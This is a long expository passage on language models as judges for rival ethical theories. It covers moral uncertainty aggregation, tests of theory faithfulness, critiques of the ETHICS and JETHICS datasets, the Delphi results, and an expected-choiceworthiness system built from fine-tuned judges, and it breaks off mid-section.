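# Language models as judges for rival ethical theories and as aggregators of their verdicts

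## Moral theories as judges, and what it means to judge faithfully

Normative ethics is the branch of philosophy concerned with what makes an act right or wrong. Philosophers have proposed several rival theories and don't agree on which is correct. Computer scientists have still tried to build these theories into machines, and *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) reviews 48 such systems. More recent work uses language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce more of it. A researcher asks a model what a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist would each conclude about an act, then combines the answers. A model that gives these answers is a per-theory judge, and each answer (permissible or not, a score, or a ranking of options) is a verdict.

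The scheme is useful only if the model derives its verdicts from the theories. The model may instead have learned one general sense of what people find acceptable and restate it in the vocabularies of the three theories. Telling which is happening requires some idea of what the theories imply and where they imply nothing definite.

### One dilemma, three theories

Ruth's neighbour, who has two small children, will lose the family's flat on Friday unless somebody provides £900. Ruth doesn't have the money, but a rich acquaintance would lend it to her if she promised to repay it by spring. She knows she could never repay it. She can make the promise anyway, or she can admit that she can't repay the money and ask for it as a gift, which he would grant perhaps one time in three. She can also do nothing.

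Act utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the available one that produces the most well-being overall. Suppose the eviction would lower the family's well-being by 90 units and losing £900 would lower the rich man's by 3. Lying then yields 87 units, asking openly yields a third of that, 29, and staying out yields nothing. On this theory Ruth should lie, and both other options are wrong because only the best available act is right.

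Kantian deontology starts from the principle on which a person acts, which the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant called a maxim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* sets out a common reading of his test in four steps. First, Ruth states her maxim, "When I need money, I will make a promise I cannot keep in order to get it." Second, she imagines it as a law of nature that everyone follows. Third, she asks whether she can conceive of acting on her maxim in such a world. Fourth, if she can, she asks whether she could rationally will to do so. Her maxim fails the third step. If everyone made false promises to get money, and everyone knew it, nobody would believe Ruth's promise and her plan could not work. A maxim that fails this step gives rise to a perfect duty, which allows no exceptions for convenience, so the lie is forbidden however much good it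 would do.

Staying out of it is easier to justify on Kant's view. A world in which nobody helps anybody is conceivable, but Kant held that no one could rationally will it. This creates only an imperfect duty, to help others sometimes and to some extent, so Ruth may choose not to help this time if she helps people on other occasions.

Kant also held that one must never treat a person merely as a means. The lie fails this standard too, since it works only by keeping the lender from knowing what he is agreeing to. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), Kantians object that consequentialism allows people to be used in this way and even requires it whenever the results are good enough.

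In virtue ethics, the right act is what a person of good character would do here. An honest person treats "that would be a lie" as a strong reason against speaking, though perhaps not a decisive one. A compassionate person does not stand by while a family loses its home. Asking openly respects both honesty and compassion, and most virtue ethicists would probably choose it. They would also criticize Ruth as unsympathetic or feeble if she stayed out, whereas the Kantian would not blame her.

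| Option | Act utilitarianism | Kantian deontology | Virtue ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise falsely | Right | Wrong | Dishonest, though kindly meant |
| Ask for a gift | Wrong | Permissible | Honest and kind; the likely choice |
| Stay out of it | Wrong | Permissible on this occasion | Unsympathetic |

Ruth's situation is a divergent case, one on which the theories give different verdicts. The utilitarian approves of the lie that the Kantian condemns, and condemns the inaction that the Kantian allows, so neither theory is simply the stricter one.

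### Where a theory does not fix the verdict

The table simplifies the theories, because each column represents only one of a theory's many versions, and other versions would lead to different entries.

Rule utilitarians judge rules by their effect on well-being, and judge an act only by whether the best rules allow it. A rule that let people promise falsely whenever it seemed useful would soon ruin the practice of promising, so a rule utilitarian could well side with Kant about Ruth's lie. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that a rule-utilitarian machine might behave just like a deontological one. The two would still differ in why their rules bind. Utilitarians also disagree about what well-being is and how to measure it, and the 90 units in the example are an assumed figure.

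Deontologists differ over which duties people have and how firmly they hold. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot with time to enter one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the right-hand room. Four people live behind the closed door on the left, and there is an even chance that they are at home. The paper's utilitarian theory sends the robot left, because saving two lives in expectation is better than saving one. Its deontological theory sends the robot right, because it includes an absolute duty to save a person in visible, immediate danger. Another deontologist might deny that visibility matters so much, or hold that duties give way once enough is at stake. Szabo and colleagues say that both theories are particular versions of utilitarianism and deontology.

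The difficulty goes deeper with virtue ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), in its 2026 revision, distinguishes four forms of the view, which disagree about what bears on the verdict. The philosopher Michael Slote holds that whether an act is right depends on the motives of the person who does it, so a judge can't reach a verdict from a case description that omits Ruth's motives. Linda Zagzebski asks instead whether a virtuous person might act that way, whatever Ruth's own motives. Christine Swanton sets out three different standards: a right act might have to be the best one possible, or merely good enough, or merely not vicious overall, which staying out of it could perhaps satisfy.

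Virtue ethics also offers no scoring rule. Its defenders have argued that no code could let a person without virtue judge every case correctly. They do offer rules of a kind, such as "do what is honest" and "do not do what is unkind". When honesty and kindness conflict, as they do for Ruth, a person has to resolve the conflict through practical wisdom, an experienced person's sense of which features of a situation count most. Many utilitarians and deontologists have also given up on rules that anyone could apply mechanically, but a utilitarian can at least say what a score would measure. If a virtue-ethics judge gives Ruth's lie 3 out of 10, it is hard to see what in the theory supports that number.

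Theory faithfulness is the degree to which a judge's verdicts and reasons follow from the named theory, including where the theory is counterintuitive. Because each family of theories contains many versions, a researcher can measure faithfulness only against a stated version, chosen before seeing the verdicts. Otherwise almost any verdict could count as faithful to deontology, for example, because some version of deontology would support it.

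### Moral uncertainty and how to act under it

The usual reason for consulting several ethical theories is moral uncertainty, which means not knowing which theory is correct even when all the non-moral facts are known. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who has £20. She can spend it on eating out or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows all this but still doesn't know whether she is obliged to give, because she is unsure how much she owes to distant strangers.

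A person in Alice's position can assign each theory a credence, a number between 0 and 1 that represents how likely she thinks the theory is to be correct. Szabo and colleagues instead define credence as the degree to which a society supports a theory. Their definition suits a machine with many stakeholders, but it measures opinion rather than the likelihood that a theory is true. She also needs each option's choiceworthiness, which is how good the option is according to one theory. MacAskill and colleagues stress that choiceworthiness need not be a number, since some theories only rank the options and some leave pairs of options incomparable.

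Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, compare several ways to turn credences into a decision, using the example of a diner named Kira. She has 40% credence in a utilitarianism that counts only human welfare, which favours the pork pie she would most enjoy. She has 30% in a version that also counts animals such as pigs but gives clams negligible weight, which favours linguine with clams. She has 10% in a version that counts all animals, which favours lentil curry. The remaining 20% is in a flat prohibition on pork, which allows either the linguine or the curry.

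Under My Favourite Theory, Kira follows whichever theory she has the highest credence in, so she orders the pie. This rule is simple, but it fails because its result depends on how one counts theories. Suppose someone is 90% sure of utilitarianism, divided evenly among ten variants, and 10% sure of egoism. Each variant has only 9%, so the rule selects egoism.

My Favourite Option avoids that trouble by choosing the option most likely to be permissible. For Kira this is the linguine, at 50%. But the rule ignores stakes. Under the human-centred theory, the wrong choice means only a slightly less pleasant dinner, while under the others it means a slaughtered animal or a broken prohibition, and the rule treats these alike. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC), which picks the option with the highest credence-weighted sum of choiceworthiness across theories, does account for stakes and would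 plausibly select the curry. But it needs a common scale for comparing the theories, and there is no agreed way to build one.

The moral parliament is meant to avoid the need for that scale. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested it in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary assembly in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the assembly decides. The outcome depends heavily on the voting rule. Newberry and Ord favour proportional chances voting, under which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

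Ruth's case shows why proportional chances reward compromise. Suppose her parliament has 60 utilitarian delegates and 40 Kantians. Under ordinary majority voting, the utilitarians choose the lie and get their 87 units without having to negotiate. Under proportional chances, with the Kantians voting for the open request, the utilitarians face a 60% chance of 87 and a 40% chance of 29, which averages about 64. Suppose someone then proposes a fourth option, in which Ruth admits that she cannot repay in cash and offers to work off the sum, which the lender would accept nine times in ten. This option is worth about 78 to the utilitarians, so they gain by switching to it despite their majority. The Kantians gain too, because it removes the 60% risk of a wrongful lie.

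A lottery could select an option that almost nobody supported. Newberry and Ord avoid this by having the delegates bargain in the belief that a lottery will follow, then choosing the option with the most votes. Only an imaginary parliament could use this method. In Kira's case, Newberry and Ord expect the winner to be lentil curry, which few delegates rank first but none strongly opposes.

One defect of the parliament is that pairwise votes can form a cycle. If three theories with equal credence rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, then two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Newberry and Ord regard this as a major theoretical fault, but one that is nearly unavoidable for any method that prevents extreme theories with low credence from dominating the decision. The proposal also leaves many details unsettled, and work on it continues.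 Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, examine the related idea of dividing charitable donations among causes in proportion to one's credence in the theories that recommend them.

All of these methods take the theories' verdicts as given. A philosopher working through Kira's dinner supplies the verdicts by hand, but an automated system needs a per-theory judge to produce them.

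### Two ways to make a judge

One way is fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Each example pairs a description of an act with a label that people have assigned with one theory in mind, as in the theory-labelled parts of the ETHICS dataset. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. This produces a separate judge for each theory, and nobody has to write the theory down. The weakness is that training rewards only matching the labels. Tolmeijer and colleagues warned that machines that learn ethics from data may learn the wrong rules, or fail on cases unlike those in their training. For example, if general disapproval predicts the "deontology" labels well enough, a model can score highly on them by learning general disapproval.

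The other way is prompting, in which the researcher names the theory in the instructions and leaves the model unchanged. *Where Paths Split* (2026) prompts the model to assess a narrator's behaviour "from a [Specific ethical framework] perspective" and return one of two verdicts with a one-sentence reason. Another prompt in the same paper gives percentage weights for deontology and utilitarianism and tells the model not to mention them in its answer. This in effect puts the credences in the instructions. Prompts can also describe the theory in much more detail. In *Ethical Reasoning over Moral Alignment* (2023), an early experiment on five GPT-series models, the researchers wrote ethical policies for four dilemmas at three levels of abstraction and fixed the correct resolution under each policy beforehand.

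Prompting takes little effort and adapts to any named theory, but it relies on what the model has already learned about that theory, and models have learned more about some theories than others. *MoReBench* (2025) asked models of that year to reason within five frameworks and scored the reasoning against criteria written for each. The models averaged 64.8% on utilitarianism and 65.9% on Kantian deontology, while scores on virtue ethics varied widely between models.

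### The single-moral-sense hypothesis

The single-moral-sense hypothesis is that all per-theory verdicts come from one learned judgement of acceptability, and the theory supplies only the wording. If *s(x)* is a model's general estimate of how acceptable an act *x* is, then under the hypothesis every judge's verdict depends on *x* only through *s(x)*, and in the same way for each theory. Replacing "utilitarian" with "deontologist" in the prompt would then change the vocabulary of the answer but not the verdict. A faithful judge's verdict, however, depends on different facts under different theories, on total well-being for the utilitarian and on the maxim for the Kantian.

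Two similar hypotheses describe behavior that is easy to mistake for faithfulness. In the first, the theory's name changes the threshold for condemning an act. The "deontologist" condemns everything below a high level of *s(x)* and the "utilitarian" condemns only what falls below a low one, so whenever they disagree, the deontologist is stricter. Ruth's case would distinguish such a pair from faithful judges, because there the utilitarian has to judge staying out of it more strictly than the deontologist does. In the second, the model has learned stock associations, such as that deontologists object to lying and to pushing people off bridges. It would reproduce the famous disagreements but have no basis for judging unfamiliar cases.

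Agreement on easy cases cannot show which of these possibilities is true. Tolmeijer and colleagues imagine a woman on the subway who helps an elderly man whom teenagers are harassing. The consequentialist approves because she spares him pain and humiliation that outweigh the teenagers' amusement, the deontologist because there is a duty to help people in distress, and the virtue ethicist because she shows benevolence and courage. Three faithful judges would all approve, but so would a single moral sense under three names. Agreement is equally likely under both explanations, so more cases like this one would not help to distinguish them.

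A judge can score well on a test made up mostly of cases on which the theories agree, even if it ignores its theory. If the theories agree on 90 cases out of 100, a judge with decent general moral sense can get those 90 right and reach about 95 by guessing on the rest. Statements of principle have a similar weakness. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) measured how often models fine-tuned towards different ethical personas agreed with 100 statements typical of virtue ethics. Models trained towards virtue ethics agreed with 90 to 95% of them, and those trained towards deontology with 80 to 96%. Agreement was lower after consequentialist training, at 72 to 86%, so the training had some effect, but the overlap is too large for agreement with such statements to identify a virtue ethicist.

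### Four tests of faithfulness

The obvious test is to collect verdicts on cases where the theories disagree, since faithful judges must then disagree too. It works best when the cases are not already famous and each theory permits some acts that the other forbids. The test also needs a baseline, which is the model's verdicts when no theory is named. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) gave models variants of the trolley problem (whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills fewer people) under ten framings, including one that named no theory. If a model's "Kantian" and "utilitarian" verdicts both stay close to that baseline, naming the theory has little effect.

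A judge could still pass by relying on stock associations, so the next test changes a feature that matters under the theory and checks whether the verdict changes. If the lender is poor, so that losing £900 would harm him by 120 units, lying does more harm than good, and the act utilitarian should switch to staying out of it. If Ruth instead has a new job and both can and intends to repay by spring, her promise is sincere, and the Kantian should withdraw the objection.

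The same edits also test whether a verdict stays the same when a feature irrelevant to the theory changes. The lender's poverty makes no difference to the Kantian verdict on the lie, which was already wrong because of its maxim. The utilitarian still recommends that Ruth take the loan after she gets a new job. Scores show the contrast more sharply than plain verdicts. A model that applies a single moral sense, whichever theory the prompt names, will probably rate deceiving a poor man as worse than deceiving a rich one, so its scores under both theories should fall together. If the model judges faithfully, the lender's poverty should change only the utilitarian score, and Ruth's new job should change only the Kantian one.

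Some features, such as the order of the options or Ruth's name, are irrelevant on every theory. *Ethical Reasoning over Moral Alignment* controlled for order by presenting each combination of dilemma and policy in six arrangements. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) examines whether a model applies an ethical stance coherently when the prompt changes but the underlying moral conflict stays the same. A judge that fails such checks is unreliable, whatever the source of its verdicts. Passing them is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a judge that relied on a single moral sense for every theory could also be perfectly stable.

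The remaining test is whether the judge's reasons belong to the theory and support the verdict. A "deontologist" who condemns Ruth's lie because the lender might find out and be hurt has reached the Kantian verdict for a utilitarian reason. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared the grounds that people and models gave for their judgements, and found a similar gap in deontology items about whether an excuse bears on a duty. Human annotators most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9% of the time), while models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0% for the leading closed models and 55.8% for open ones). Models also cited promise-keeping much less than people did, and cited harm, respect and justice more. A model can therefore agree that an act is wrong but miss the duty that made it wrong, which is roughly what one would expect if it were relying on a general sense of wrongness.

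Even suitable reasons don't prove that a model judged faithfully, since it may reach a verdict first and compose the justification afterwards. A stricter test would remove the fact that the stated reason relies on and check whether the verdict changes. Researchers had hardly begun to do this by mid-2025. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models. Thirteen tested whether instructions such as prompts could steer a model's moral outlook, and 33 asked models to justify their verdicts. None checked whether the verdicts depended on the justifications given.

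## The ETHICS dataset and what its theory-labelled parts measure

Fine-tuning a separate judge for each theory requires thousands of examples labelled according to that theory. Researchers usually take them from ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 English texts introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020). Three of its five parts are named after utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, and the other two cover justice and commonsense morality. Some researchers have fine-tuned a model on each theory's part and combined the outputs, and others have trained probes on the same items. The conclusions this work can support about the theories depend on what the labels record.

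### How the dataset came about

English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain wrote most of the texts as paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They wrote and labelled short scenarios, other workers labelled the same scenarios again, and Hendrycks and colleagues removed items without clear agreement. The longer commonsense items come from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask readers whether they were in the wrong. The labels for these items come from the readers' votes.

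The researchers wanted judgements that nearly everybody shares, so they avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment. This makes the labels more dependable, but it also removes many of the cases on which a utilitarian and a Kantian would disagree.

| Part | What the model decides | Items for training / test / hard test | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | Whether a reason justifies a change in treatment, or a claim to deserve something | 21,791 / 2,704 / 2,052 | All four items in a group |
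| Deontology | Whether an excuse, or a duty that comes with a role, is reasonable | 18,164 / 3,596 / 3,536 | All four items in a group |
| Virtue ethics | Whether a person in a scene shows a given trait | 28,245 / 4,975 / 4,780 | All five items in a group |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two scenarios is more pleasant | 13,738 / 4,808 / 4,272 | The right order |
| Commonsense morality | Whether the narrator did something clearly wrong | 13,910 / 3,885 / 3,964 | The single item |

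In one justice item, a volunteer at a homeless shelter has stopped giving Jenny extra food. The model should accept the reason that Jenny was reselling the food and reject the reason that she is pregnant. In one commonsense item, the narrator goes to a crosswalk and presses either the button or the accelerator, and the model should judge only pressing the accelerator to be wrong.

In three parts of ETHICS, the items come in groups of near-identical texts, and a model earns credit only if it gets the whole group right. Tossing a coin for each item in a group of four gets them all right one time in 16, or 6.3%. A virtue group contains one trait that fits the scene and four that don't, so a model that answers "yes" at random a fifth of the time gets 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or 8.2%, of the groups right. The rule also gives fairly accurate models low scores. A model that gets 84% of single deontology items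 right, with its mistakes falling at random, completes only about half the groups, since 0.84⁴ ≈ 0.50. A score of 50% is therefore respectable on deontology, even though random guessing would earn the same score on utilitarianism.

Each part also has a hard test set. Hendrycks and colleagues filled it with items that existing models tended to get wrong, so that a model would gain less from superficial cues such as a single nasty word. ALBERT-xxlarge, the best model they tried in 2020, averaged 71.0% across the five ordinary test sets and 47.9% across the hard ones. Some of that drop comes from how the hard items were chosen, since models of the same generation tended to get them wrong.

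### How far each task is from its theory

One utilitarian pair compares cooking breakfast with cooking breakfast and then throwing it up. Workers ranked such scenarios by how pleasant they were for the main character, and the model learns a function *U* that scores each scenario. If workers ranked scenario *a* above scenario *b*, training increases σ(*U*(*a*) − *U*(*b*)), where σ turns any number into a probability.

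Unlike act utilitarianism, this task doesn't add up everybody's well-being or compare the acts open to an agent. Suppose the narrator finds a wallet in both scenarios, keeping the cash in one and handing the wallet in untouched in the other. A worker could sensibly rank keeping the cash as more pleasant for the narrator, and the model would then learn to score it higher, although a utilitarian would also count the owner's loss. In Ruth's case, the family's eviction and the lender's loss would count only so far as Ruth felt good or bad about them.

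Applying *U* to each affected person and adding the scores would not solve this problem, because the sum would not be total well-being. The training data contain only rankings, so a wide gap between two scores shows how confidently the model predicts the workers' order, which need not match how much more pleasant one scenario is than the other. Going to the dentist and losing a leg might score equally far below an afternoon off, since workers would rank the afternoon off above either without hesitation.

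The deontology part has two kinds of item. Some state a person's role and a supposed duty, and the model decides whether the duty is reasonable for that role. Others give a request or a reminder followed by an excuse, and the model decides whether the excuse is reasonable. For example, if the reminder is "Aren't you supposed to be painting the house?", the model should accept the excuse that it is raining and reject the excuse that the clients have already paid in full.

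These are at least questions about duty, but a utilitarian would give the same answers, because rain ruins fresh paint and people who take the money and leave do a good deal of harm. Answering the item doesn't require identifying the painter's maxim or deciding whether it could be a universal law. Nor does it require deciding whether a duty still binds when breaking it would do more good, as in Ruth's case, and a judge could assess every excuse in the dataset correctly without having a view on whether Ruth may lie.

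A virtue item pairs a short scene with a trait word, and the model judges whether a character shows that trait. If a woman instantly returns the excess change a shop clerk gave her, the model should answer that she shows honesty but not, say, resentment. Someone could do this by knowing what the words mean, without holding any moral opinions. The label records which trait the scene displays, not whether the act was right or what a virtuous person would have done instead. The items also never set two virtues against each other the way Ruth's situation does. If an item described Ruth making her false promise, a judge with a perfect score would answer "dishonest", and so would a utilitarian who approved of the lie.

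The formats also make the theories harder to compare. In each of the three parts, the model answers a different question about different texts. No act in the dataset has a utilitarian, a deontological and a virtue label, so the labels can't conflict, and ETHICS lacks the divergent cases needed to test faithfulness. If a researcher fine-tunes three judges on the dataset and then has them all assess the same act, at least some of them will be given text unlike anything in their training.

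### The philosophers' critique, and what the authors had claimed

Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), in *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, trace these mismatches to a mistake about how moral theories differ. ETHICS ties deontology to rules, utilitarianism to pleasure and virtue ethics to character traits, but any serious theory addresses all three. The theories differ in structure, meaning which notion is basic and which others it explains. A consequentialist can define a virtue as a trait that tends to have good results, and a deontologist can define it as a trait of people who reliably do their duty. Virtue ethicists reject both definitions because they treat virtue as fundamental. Rule utilitarians also rely on rules, so using rules doesn't make a theory deontological, and the ETHICS items don't test how anyone chose the rule.

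This argument seems right, and it suggests a better kind of item. An evaluator could tell the judge that a rule against false promises no longer benefits anyone, then ask whether the rule still binds. A rule utilitarian should drop the rule, while a Kantian should keep it. None of the three ETHICS formats allows that question.

Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, who trained as academic philosophers, then drew 100 random items from each theory-labelled part and relabelled them. They disagreed with the crowdworkers' ranking on 19% of the utilitarian pairs. They also found that 17% of the utilitarian items and 8% of the deontology items lacked the context needed to answer properly, and that 18% of the deontology items could be answered without any ethics, just by knowing what is physically impossible. They give no comparable figure for virtue ethics.

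These percentages are rough because the samples are small. The true rate of disagreement on utilitarian pairs, for example, could be anywhere from about 12% to 28%. The critics also don't report how often they agreed with each other, and careful people can disagree about how pleasant something is. But if the 19% disagreement rate holds across the dataset, a judge who ranked every pair as these philosophers did would score about 81%. ALBERT-xxlarge had already reached 81.9% on the ordinary utilitarian test in 2020, so gains beyond that level may partly reflect skill at predicting crowdworkers' rankings that a philosopher would reject.

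They also raise two objections of principle to the utilitarian part. First, ranking by pleasantness presupposes hedonism, the view that well-being consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain, which many utilitarians have abandoned. Second, utilitarianism is one kind of consequentialism, so it is misleading to set it beside deontology and virtue ethics, which are whole families of theories.

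Their broadest objection is that moral theory may be the wrong basis for testing machines, since they doubt that people who behave well do so by applying theories. They would rather start from questionnaires that psychologists have validated across cultures. The objection is fair when ETHICS is used to predict how a model will behave, but it is weaker against per-theory judges, whose only purpose is to apply a theory.

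The stated aim of Hendrycks and colleagues partly answers this objection, because it doesn't require a model to reason as a Kantian. They set out to assess "a language model's knowledge of basic concepts of morality". Their summary of the dataset lists justice, well-being, duties, virtues and commonsense morality, although the parts that cover well-being and duties are named after theories. Read this way, the utilitarian part tests one thing a utilitarian has to know, and a judge who couldn't tell that vomiting makes breakfast less pleasant would certainly make a bad utilitarian. Hendrycks and colleagues also present the work as a way to predict widespread moral judgements, which might help to steer chatbots or restrain learning agents.

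The reply answers the argument about structure, at least for the dataset as its authors describe it. It doesn't address the relabelling, because mislabelled pairs and missing context also harm a test of basic concepts. Nor does it justify later users in taking the names literally. *Prompt and Prejudice* (2024) wrongly describes the utilitarian part as evaluating actions by the overall well-being of all individuals involved. *Where Paths Split* used some 13,700 utilitarian training items to locate ethical reasoning inside a model, and asked which situation was "more pleasant from a utilitarian perspective", a phrase of little use to utilitarians. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* was more careful and treated ETHICS as raw material, keeping utilitarian items only where the choice required comparing overall welfare and virtue items only where a morally significant trait was at issue.

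### JETHICS and its revised definitions

*JETHICS* (Takeshita and Rzepka, 2025) is a Japanese dataset of about 78,000 items, built by the same method as ETHICS. Crowdworkers again wrote and labelled the items, and three or four others checked each label. The paper restates what several parts are meant to test, with definitions closer to those used in philosophy than the ones in ETHICS.

In the utilitarian part, the label now marks the situation with greater well-being, whereas in ETHICS it marked the more pleasant one. In the deontology part, the items about roles represent agent-relative duties, which depend on who the agent is. For example, a parent must protect their own child. The items about requests represent prima facie duties, which hold unless something weightier overrides them, and an excuse is a claim that something does. The task therefore fits the deontology of philosophers who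 recognize many duties of varying weight, but not Kant's. The virtue task changed little.

The new definitions changed the items less than one might hope. When Takeshita and Rzepka tested models on the utilitarian part, they asked which situation was happier for the person in it or for the person who acted, which is still a question about one person's welfare. In one pair, dry air either makes a futon dry faster or makes somebody thirsty. For the deontology part, they asked what most people would judge appropriate, which makes the task a prediction of opinion. In one of the request items, somebody is asked to wash their hands and answers that there is no washroom. This excuse is valid under any moral theory because the act is impossible.

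Agreement among the Japanese workers was also weakest on the utilitarian part. Takeshita and Rzepka measured it with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.78 for roles, 0.61 for requests and 0.59 for virtue ethics, but only 0.18 for utilitarianism. Takeshita and Rzepka suspect that workers applied their personal ideas of well-being, and they removed the items on which votes split. The remaining pairs are presumably so obvious that personal ideas made no difference, which makes them poorly suited to testing for distinctively utilitarian judgement.

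GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, scored 93.4% on this utilitarian part, 87.6% on roles, 53.2% on requests and 44.5% on virtue ethics, after seeing eight examples of each task. JETHICS kept the rule that a group counts as correct only if every item in it is right. If errors fell at random, getting 44.5% of groups of five right would correspond to getting about 85% of single items right, so much of the gap between the utilitarian and virtue ethics scores comes from the scoring rather than from how well GPT-4o applies each theory.

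### Delphi: ordinary moral judgement carried over to the theories

We can also learn what the parts measure by seeing what helps a model do well on them. Delphi is useful here because it was trained on ordinary moral judgement and no theory, and is about as close as anyone has come to deliberately building a single moral sense. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained it on 1.7 million judgements by crowdworkers about everyday situations, from which it learned that helping a friend is good but helping a friend spread fake news is bad. They used examples partly because people don't agree on general moral principles.

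Jiang and colleagues then fine-tuned Delphi on only 100 examples from each ETHICS task. They did the same with two models that lacked Delphi's moral training. T5-11B is the general language model Delphi was built from, and UNICORN is the intermediate stage, T5-11B with extra training in non-moral common sense. The percentages below are for the ordinary test sets.

| Model | Justice | Deontology | Virtue ethics | Utilitarianism | Commonsense morality |
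|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.6 | 82.8 | 69.9 |
| UNICORN | 47.6 | 24.7 | 20.1 | 80.3 | 72.8 |
| Delphi | 55.6 | 49.6 | 29.5 | 84.9 | 81.0 |

Delphi also led on every hard test, scoring 31.0% on deontology against 11.0% for T5-11B, and 18.2% on virtue ethics against 0.8%. The commonsense scores deserve little weight, because Delphi's original training data already included short items from that part. In the *Nature Machine Intelligence* version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) conclude that a model trained on general moral judgements adapts effectively to different theoretical frameworks.

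The most informative result is on deontology, where common sense alone raised the score by about 8 points and moral training added another 25. So everyday knowledge of what people owe each other, without any deontological theory, accounts for a large share of success on this part. Scoring by group exaggerates the gap between the models. If errors were randomly scattered, scores of 49.6% and 16.9% on groups would correspond to about 84% and 64% on single items.

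On virtue ethics, the contrast between 29.5% and 1.6% looks even more dramatic but means less. T5-11B's 1.6% is worse than random guessing. A model that answers "no" to every trait gets four items in five right but never completes a group, and T5-11B, with perhaps 20 positive examples to learn from, may have done nearly that. UNICORN scored 20.1%, so about two thirds of the improvement came before any moral training. Matching a trait word to a scene seems to depend more on common sense and vocabulary than on ethics.

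On utilitarianism, plain T5-11B scored nearly as well as Delphi, which had additional moral training. This fits the suspicion that ranking scenarios by pleasantness is barely a moral task. But so many of the labels are questionable that there may have been little room to improve, which makes the result weaker evidence than it seems.

We would expect these results if the single-moral-sense hypothesis were true, since one learned judgement of acceptability should help with every part that calls for moral judgement. But judges who share moral knowledge can still reach different verdicts. A human Kantian and a human utilitarian both grew up learning that one should keep appointments and feed the dog, and both would use that knowledge to answer ETHICS items, yet they would still disagree about Ruth. Jiang and colleagues did not give their fine-tuned copies of Delphi the same divergent cases, so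 we can't tell from the experiment whether the deontology and utilitarian copies had become different judges or one judge that had learned several answer formats. The formats are a real concern because Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, found that probes trained on these parts rely partly on surface features of the templates.

*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022) tested Delphi with statements adapted from the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a nine-item psychological questionnaire. Part of the scale measures impartial beneficence, the belief that everyone's welfare counts equally, and the rest measures instrumental harm, the belief that one may harm some people for the greater good. Delphi agreed with every scenario about impartial beneficence, which most people find attractive, and with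 none about instrumental harm, which makes utilitarianism controversial.

Fraser and colleagues also explain why an easier test would have missed this. Delphi rated running over one person to save four as more acceptable than running over four to save one. A utilitarian and a deontologist would probably agree that four deaths are worse than one, but they differ over whether running over the one person is permissible.

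Fraser and colleagues questioned the public demonstration version of Delphi, not the copy fine-tuned on the utilitarian items. Fine-tuning on 100 examples could in principle have changed the model's answers to their questions, but this seems unlikely, since the items concern how pleasant a scenario is for one person and none involves deciding whether harming somebody is worth it. A model could score 84.9% on these items and still reject every harm done for the greater good.

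## Three fine-tuned models combined by expected choiceworthiness

In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) fine-tuned one model on each of the three theory-labelled parts of ETHICS, had all three score the same acts, and merged the scores by maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC). Philosophers had already proposed MEC for machines, but Takeshita and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to implement and test it. Jiang and colleagues could not have combined the verdicts of their fine-tuned copies of Delphi this way, because they never gave the copies the same act to judge.

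They wanted to use theories because common sense can be wrong. A model like Delphi, which learns from everyday moral judgements, will repeat whatever mistakes most people make.

### Turning three outputs into scores

Each judge is a copy of DeBERTa-v3-large, a Microsoft language model that researchers use to classify text rather than write it. All three did well on the ordinary test sets for the tasks they had trained on, getting 81.6% of the utilitarian pairs, 78.0% of the deontology groups and 76.3% of the virtue groups right. If errors were randomly scattered, the deontology and virtue scores would correspond to judging about 94% and 95% of single items correctly.

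None of these tasks involves judging whether an act is right, so Takeshita and colleagues had to convert each judge's output into a score for an act. This was easiest for the utilitarian judge, which already produces a number for how pleasant a scenario is. They used that number directly as the act's choiceworthiness.

For the deontological judge, they adapted the role items, which pair a sentence such as "I am a teacher at a high school" with a supposed duty. They changed the role to "I am a human" and put the act where the duty would go. The score is the judge's probability that the act is permissible. But the judge had learned to recognize duties, and most permissible acts aren't duties. To take an example from *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, a teacher has no duty to cook dinner for the students, but doing so isn't wrong. A judge that had learned the role task perfectly might therefore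 give low scores to harmless acts.

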